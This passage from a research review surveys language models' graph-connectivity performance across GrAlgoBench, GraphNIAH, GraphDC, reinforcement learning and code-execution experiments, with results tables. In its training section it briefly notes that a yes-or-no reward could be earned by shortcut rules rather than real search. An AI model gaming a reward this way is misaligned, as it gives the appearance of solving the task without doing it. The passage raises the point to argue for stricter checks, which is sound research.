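Edges, distances and mention counts stayed the same throughout, so neither a harder graph nor mention counting can explain this drop. Longer text evidently made the task harder, although long names are also harder to copy and compare than short ones. This is consistent with the near-perfect scores on chains in walking order, because prompt length need not matter when the model can read straight through, but it does when the model has to keep searching the prompt for the next piece of information.

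The format of the graph mattered much less than in the tests of 2023 and 2024. The models performed about equally well with edge lists, neighbour lists, tables and numbered nodes.

Zhang and colleagues had o3-mini label the errors in the written reasoning for wrong answers, and three postgraduate students checked a sample. In Qwen3-32B's answers to the Distance-k group, choosing an unsuitable algorithm accounted for only 5.5% of the errors. Mistakes in carrying out the algorithm, mostly wrong updates and omissions, accounted for 35.3%, and misremembering the graph accounted for more than 21%. Another 37.7% were redundant steps, which lengthen the reasoning but don't always make the answer wrong.

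This is some evidence against shortcuts, since a written plan to count mentions should fall under unsuitable algorithms. The analysis would not detect a cue that influenced the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

Reasoning models often check their own work, but this helped little. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the checks by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, found an earlier error. (A check can't find an error where there is none, so the figure makes the checks look somewhat worse than they are.)

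### Citation graphs

The most recent of these tests, *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), returns to yes-or-no connectivity. It uses graphs built from scientific papers published since April 2026, with an edge between two papers if one cites the other. The model is given a prompt of up to 200,000 tokens containing the papers' titles, authors and reference lists, shuffled among unrelated text. It has to determine whether citations, followed in either direction, lead from one paper to another.

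Each graph for these questions has two components of equal size, with 100 to 250 papers each, which the generator draws in the same way. The answer is yes if the two papers are in the same component and no otherwise. False trails of the same length as the true path lead away from both papers, so a search from either end has to rule out an alternative.

In this design, mention counts have the same distribution in yes and no questions, so they aren't a useful cue. The design doesn't vary the counts independently, as the two-by-two design would, so it can't measure whether they have a small influence on a model that mostly searches.

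Tran and Saparov tested eight models, all at low reasoning effort. Depth is the number of papers on the path, so two papers at depth 32 are 31 citations apart. All but the last column give the share of connected pairs that each model recognised:

| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | Depth 32 | Unconnected pairs right at depth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 93% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
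| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 76% | 14% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 79% | 35% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 64% | 35% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 36% |

At depths 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered no to almost every question, so their accuracy was about 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, did far better up to depth 16, but at depth 32 it answered yes to 64% of the unconnected pairs. Each cell has only 14 to 22 questions, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear.

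The eight models do not include GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.6 results are for models from July 2026 at a low setting, so they don't show how newer models or higher settings would perform.

### Why the models answered no

At depth 4, the seven models tested answered yes to between 76% and 100% of the connected pairs but to at most 6% of the unconnected ones. A model that relied on counting mentions would answer yes about equally often to both kinds of pair, so mention counting does not explain these results.

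The results in the table are consistent with models that search over a limited range, then answer "yes" if they find a path and "no" otherwise. A fixed preference for "no" doesn't fit, because the same models nearly always recognised short paths. Defaulting to "no" leaves a model at 50% here but would leave it at zero in DeepRD, where "no path" is never right.

Tran and Saparov's other experiments support the idea that the models stopped searching too early. In a multiple-choice version, the model had to pick the only reachable paper out of four. At depth 32, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although it had recognised none of the connected pairs at that depth in the yes-or-no version.

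They then added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, stating that none of the papers was reachable. This option was never correct. The results over all depths were:

| Model | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with five options | Average output tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 14% | 639 and 306 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 72% | 15% | 19,620 and 10,955 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 97% | 5,272 and 5,703 |

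Luna and Qwen3.5 35B chose the new option in about 85 of 100 questions and wrote roughly half as much as they did without it. One extra line barely lengthens a prompt of this size, so input length alone can't have caused the drop. These two models seem to stop sooner when they can give a negative answer.

Luna's few hundred tokens would not have been enough for a full written search. A component has 175 papers on average, so listing each title once, at ten tokens per title, takes 1,750 tokens. The model might do part of the search without writing it down, but its answers to a third task, which requires a number instead of a yes or no, suggest that it covers little of the graph. When Luna had to count all the papers reachable from a given one, its typical answer was 30% of the true number, and Qwen3.5 35B's was 16%. Almost all their counts were too low.

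At high reasoning effort, Luna's accuracy on the 100 problems across all three tasks rose from 38% to 48%. It still solved every problem it had solved before, but used about eight times as many output tokens. With more effort, Qwen3.5 35B stayed at about 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no consistent change. Tran and Saparov did not run GPT-5.6 Sol at higher settings.

Long input may still have made the models stop earlier. Lengthening the context from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens made no significant difference to the two models tested, but 200,000 tokens is already very long, and Luna did poorly even at that length.

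The design also leaves a possible shortcut in place, since a model might guess from how closely related two papers appear, as Tran and Saparov acknowledge. Papers a few citations apart usually share a subject, while papers 31 citations apart may not. A model that answered yes when the titles were similar and no otherwise would do well at depth 4 on both kinds of pair, but would answer no to nearly everything at depth 32. It could also beat chance on the multiple-choice questions by picking the most similar title.

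An abandoned search is the best-supported explanation so far, mainly because of the low counts and the shorter reasoning. In the sense used here it is not a shortcut, because the model isn't reading its answer off a surface cue. Three changes to the test would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Without the unrelated text | With codes instead of titles | If a "no" requires a list of every paper reached |
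|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned search | Little change | Little change | The list breaks off early |
| Long input | More long paths found | Little change | The list has gaps throughout |
| Similar subjects | Little change | Short paths missed too | The list doesn't match the citations |

Replacing the titles with codes is the most informative of the three for studying shortcuts. It removes the subject matter but keeps every citation, so a large drop at depth 4 would show that the models had been using the subject matter. The codes should be about as long and as easy to copy as the titles. Otherwise, some of the drop could come from copying errors, as in the renaming tests of 2024.

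### Dividing the graph among agents

If the difficulty is searching a long list, giving the model less to search may help. *GraphDC* (Li and Cui, 2026) splits a graph into clusters with an ordinary clustering algorithm. A separate copy of a language model, called an agent, examines each cluster, and a master agent combines the agents' findings with the edges between clusters.

In their example, the agents must determine whether node 27 in one cluster is connected to node 97 in another. One agent finds which exit nodes (nodes with an edge to another cluster) node 27 can reach, and a second does the same for node 97. The master agent then checks whether an edge between the clusters joins two of these exit nodes. In general, the agents must also report which exit nodes are connected to one another, because a path can leave a cluster and come back.

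Li and Cui used GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model. These are its connectivity scores on their own graphs, for which they chose pairs of nodes that were relatively far apart:

| Nodes | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | GraphDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 20–40 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 40–60 | 72.5% | 72.3% | 85.5% |
| 60–80 | 74.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| 80–100 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 81.7% |

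Splitting the graph made no difference on graphs of up to 40 nodes. On larger graphs, it added 4 to 13 points over the better of the two prompts. The 24% gain that Li and Cui report for the largest graphs is a relative gain over chain-of-thought prompting, the weaker of the two prompts.

The scores don't separate yes from no answers, so some of the gain could come from a weaker bias toward one answer. In cycle detection, the ordinary prompts produced yes answers to most questions about graphs of more than 40 nodes, and scores were about 50%. The table wouldn't show a similar bias on connectivity.

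GraphDC also scored 83.1% on NLGraph's hard connectivity questions. Li and Cui compare this with the 77% that text-davinci-003 reached in 2023, so the gain reflects a newer model as well as the division into clusters. GraphDC's score is far below the 99% that o3-mini reached without agents.

A more basic limit of the method is that the clustering algorithm needs the whole graph in machine-readable form, and a program with that input can decide connectivity exactly with a few more lines of code.

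### Training on graph problems

Reinforcement learning is a natural remedy to try, because a program can check whether a path is valid and reward the model if it is. The evidence in these studies on whether it works is indirect. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and R1 scored 96% on NLGraph's hard questions, compared with 79% for V3. On GrAlgoBench's Distance-k group, Qwen3-32B scored 69% on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes with reasoning and 35% with reasoning switched off. On graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, the advantage almost disappeared, with scores of 9% and 7%.

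Neither comparison tests the effect of training a model on connectivity problems. Rameshkumar and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on harder graphs and checking whether the gains carry over to the same problems stated in ordinary language.

The results of such training would depend heavily on what is rewarded. If the model only has to say yes or no, any rule that beats 50% earns a reward, including "yes unless a node is missing from the list". Requiring a valid path for a yes and a complete list of reachable nodes for a no would reward only a successful search. The training graphs also need to match what the model can do, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments with small transformers. A model that never solves graphs with a lookahead of 300 would get no reward on them, so training would have to begin with shorter searches.

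### Writing and running code

The largest gains came from letting the model write a program and run it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three GrAlgoBench tasks. These are the results for Distance-k on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes, again by majority vote:

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 10.0% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3% | 100% |

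Another task was to connect all the nodes using the set of edges with the lowest total weight. At this size, all three models got every majority vote wrong without code but scored between 84% and 100% with it.

A correct search program uses every edge it receives, and mention counts don't affect its answer. The remaining risks are that the model copies the graph into the program incorrectly or writes the wrong program. Zhang and colleagues left code out of their main test because a test that allows code doesn't measure whether the model itself can keep track of a graph, though this doesn't matter to someone who only needs the right answer.

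Code helps most when the edges are explicit. GraphNIAH's reference lists follow a fixed template, so a short program could probably extract the citations, but none of Tran and Saparov's experiments compared models with and without code. In ordinary prose, the model first has to decide which sentences state a relation and which only mention two names close together. A surface cue could mislead the model here, and the program would then correctly search the wrong graph.
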